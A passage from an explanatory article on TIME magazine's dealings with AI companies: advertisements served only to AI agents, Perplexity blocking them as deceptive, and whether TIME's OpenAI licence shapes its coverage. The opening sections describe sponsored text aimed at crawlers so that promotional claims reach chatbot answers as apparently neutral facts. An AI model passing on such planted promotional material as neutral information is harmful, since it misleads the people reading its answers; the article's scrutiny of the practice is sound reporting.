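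One of those pages is Perrigo's 2023 investigation of OpenAI's lobbying. An agent that requests it now gets a long text about PMI before the story. The text opens with "Sponsored content" and the sponsor's name, but then describes PMI's main qualification, in the tone of an encyclopedia, as "widely considered a valuable certification". It also gives two figures for how much more certified managers earn, 16% and 17%, taken from different editions of PMI's salary survey. TIME's later advertisements also have a machine-readable tag marking them as sponsored, which the PMI advertisement lacks.

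AI companies have since begun advertising with TIME too. Amazon Web Services sponsors the copy of Sibley's memo on TIME's growth that is meant for AI agents, where it promotes its AI workspace, AWS Quick. Amazon also has a content deal with TIME and is a large investor in Anthropic.

Less than two weeks after Digiday reported on the advertisements, Perplexity confirmed that it had blocked them from influencing its search index. It called them deceptive and warned that publishers who used them risked a lower trust score in the index, according to Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’*. Howard told The Media Copilot that TIME had met with Perplexity, shown it the two versions of a page side by side and kept its position. He called the format "the most transparent and cleanest way" to give a crawler the information.

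The material has a label at the top, so "deceptive" is too strong a word for it. But the label is meant for the agent, and the person who reads the chatbot's answer may never see it. Robert Webster, an AI marketing consultant, told Digiday that a promotional claim could end up "cited as a neutral fact" once the label was gone. The advertiser is paying to change what the chatbot tells people, and would presumably get less for its money if every answer added that a bank had supplied the information. Readers of TIME's ordinary pages don't see the advertisements, though TIME has discussed them openly with the trade press.

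The business shows how much TIME has come to rely on AI traffic. Howard said that on most days the site gets more visits from bots than from people, with especially large spikes when TIME publishes one of its lists. He described the agent advertisements as an "obvious extension" of list sponsorship, and TIME can now earn money from the TIME100 lists through advertisements aimed at AI agents as well as through dinners. Fast Company Middle East pointed out that the advertiser pays instead of the AI company, which probably wouldn't have paid anyway, and that the model works only if AI companies keep copying the pages. The model also depends on those companies not discarding the advertisements.

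Howard has argued that an advertisement shown to an agent may be worth more than one shown to a person, because AI companies store what they collect. His evidence is that some TIME articles get more visitors from AI services than citations in them. That would also happen if TIME's tracking tools missed some citations, and he has called the way these services produce answers a "black box", according to Digiday.

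Perplexity's threat to lower TIME's trust score is the clearest public example of an AI company using its commercial power against the magazine. A lower score could make TIME's journalism harder to find, but TIME did not give in. However, the dispute was about advertising, and giving in would have cost TIME money, whereas an editor who dropped a story under pressure might save the magazine money.

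### Before and after the licence

If the licence had softened TIME's coverage of OpenAI, that coverage should look different after June 2024. Perrigo's two investigations from 2023, on Kenyan data workers and on lobbying in Brussels, relied on documents. TIME's most prominent later article about the company is the cover story of August 2026. In a staff memo published by TIME (2026), Jacobs and a colleague said the story drew on "unprecedented access inside the company".

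The later story was critical too, so the bigger change was in where the information came from. TIME was already relying on access to Anthropic in the spring of 2024, before the OpenAI licence existed, which weakens the suspicion that the licence led OpenAI to grant access and TIME to stop looking for documents.

Three stories can't prove or rule out that the licence influenced TIME's coverage. The cover story had a different writer and appeared three years after the others, when OpenAI was a much larger company with different problems. One leaked document in 2025 could have produced another damaging investigation, whatever the contract said. The comparison also wouldn't show the most likely effect of a licence, because an editor who wanted to avoid trouble would not assign the story. And the licence may have affected coverage before the two companies announced it, while they were still negotiating.

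OpenAI signed a contract with TIME even though the magazine had investigated it twice the year before, so critical reporting did not prevent the deal. The August memo also announced the hiring of Naomi Nix, who had covered Meta for the Washington Post, and Manisha Ganguly, an investigative reporter from the Guardian. A publisher that wanted to keep its AI partners comfortable would be unlikely to make these hires.

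In the memo, Jacobs and his colleague praised the access to OpenAI but did not mention the licence. Readers would not look for a disclosure in a staff memo, so the omission doesn't settle whether TIME tells them about the licence in its stories. TIME should disclose it in any article about OpenAI, just as it has disclosed Salesforce's investment in Anthropic in several articles about that company. The licence is, if anything, closer to the newsroom than that investment, because the contract is TIME's own.

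A better test would compare all of TIME's OpenAI coverage over several years with that of similar magazines that have no licensing deal with the company. The New York Times would be a poor comparison because it is suing OpenAI and so has its own financial interest.

### The arguments for and against licensing

Howard argued for licensing on the grounds that AI companies already have publishers' articles. A publisher can sue, wait or negotiate, and he expected terms to get worse as more publishers ask for deals. He admitted that a publisher is in a stronger position if it can threaten to sue. He called the media's history with technology companies "a series of Faustian bargains", but thought this time the companies had enough money to make the bargain worthwhile.

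He was probably right to hurry. In The Wall Street Journal's *Marketplaces Are the Next Frontier in Publisher Deals With AI Companies*, he said that one-off deals were desirable but "not readily available". The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reported that training was becoming less common in the contracts, so a publisher that waited may have missed the chance to sell its archive for training.

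His argument is stronger for old articles than for new ones. A publisher can't take back articles a developer has already used for training, but it can still sell or withhold new reporting, at least from crawlers that respect a refusal. TIME's list of approved agents shows that it knows how to refuse access to others.

Critics doubt that publishers get what they were promised. CJR reported that researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found many cases in which ChatGPT's search tool cited articles inaccurately, and that publishers faced this risk whether or not they let OpenAI include their work. This weakens one of TIME's main public reasons for signing, which was to spread trusted information with proper credit. However, the tests date from the tool's first weeks in late 2024, and the technology has improved a great deal since.

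Another objection is that AI companies can "pick winners" by paying large, well-known publishers and ignoring the rest. A local newspaper without a deal still competes with chatbots for readers but isn't paid. TIME can't fix that by refusing the money, but its readers should bear in mind its financial interest in these deals when it reports on copyright disputes between AI companies and publishers.

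The Media Copilot pointed out that the AI company controls the chatbot, the data about what people ask and the relationship with the reader. If people get used to reading TIME's reporting inside ChatGPT, TIME will have fewer visitors of its own and a weaker position when the contract comes up for renewal, even if OpenAI pays it well now. The contract's undisclosed price and end date are therefore important for judging TIME's independence. Howard has a good commercial reason to keep them private, since he is still negotiating with other companies, but without them readers can't tell how much TIME would lose by offending OpenAI.
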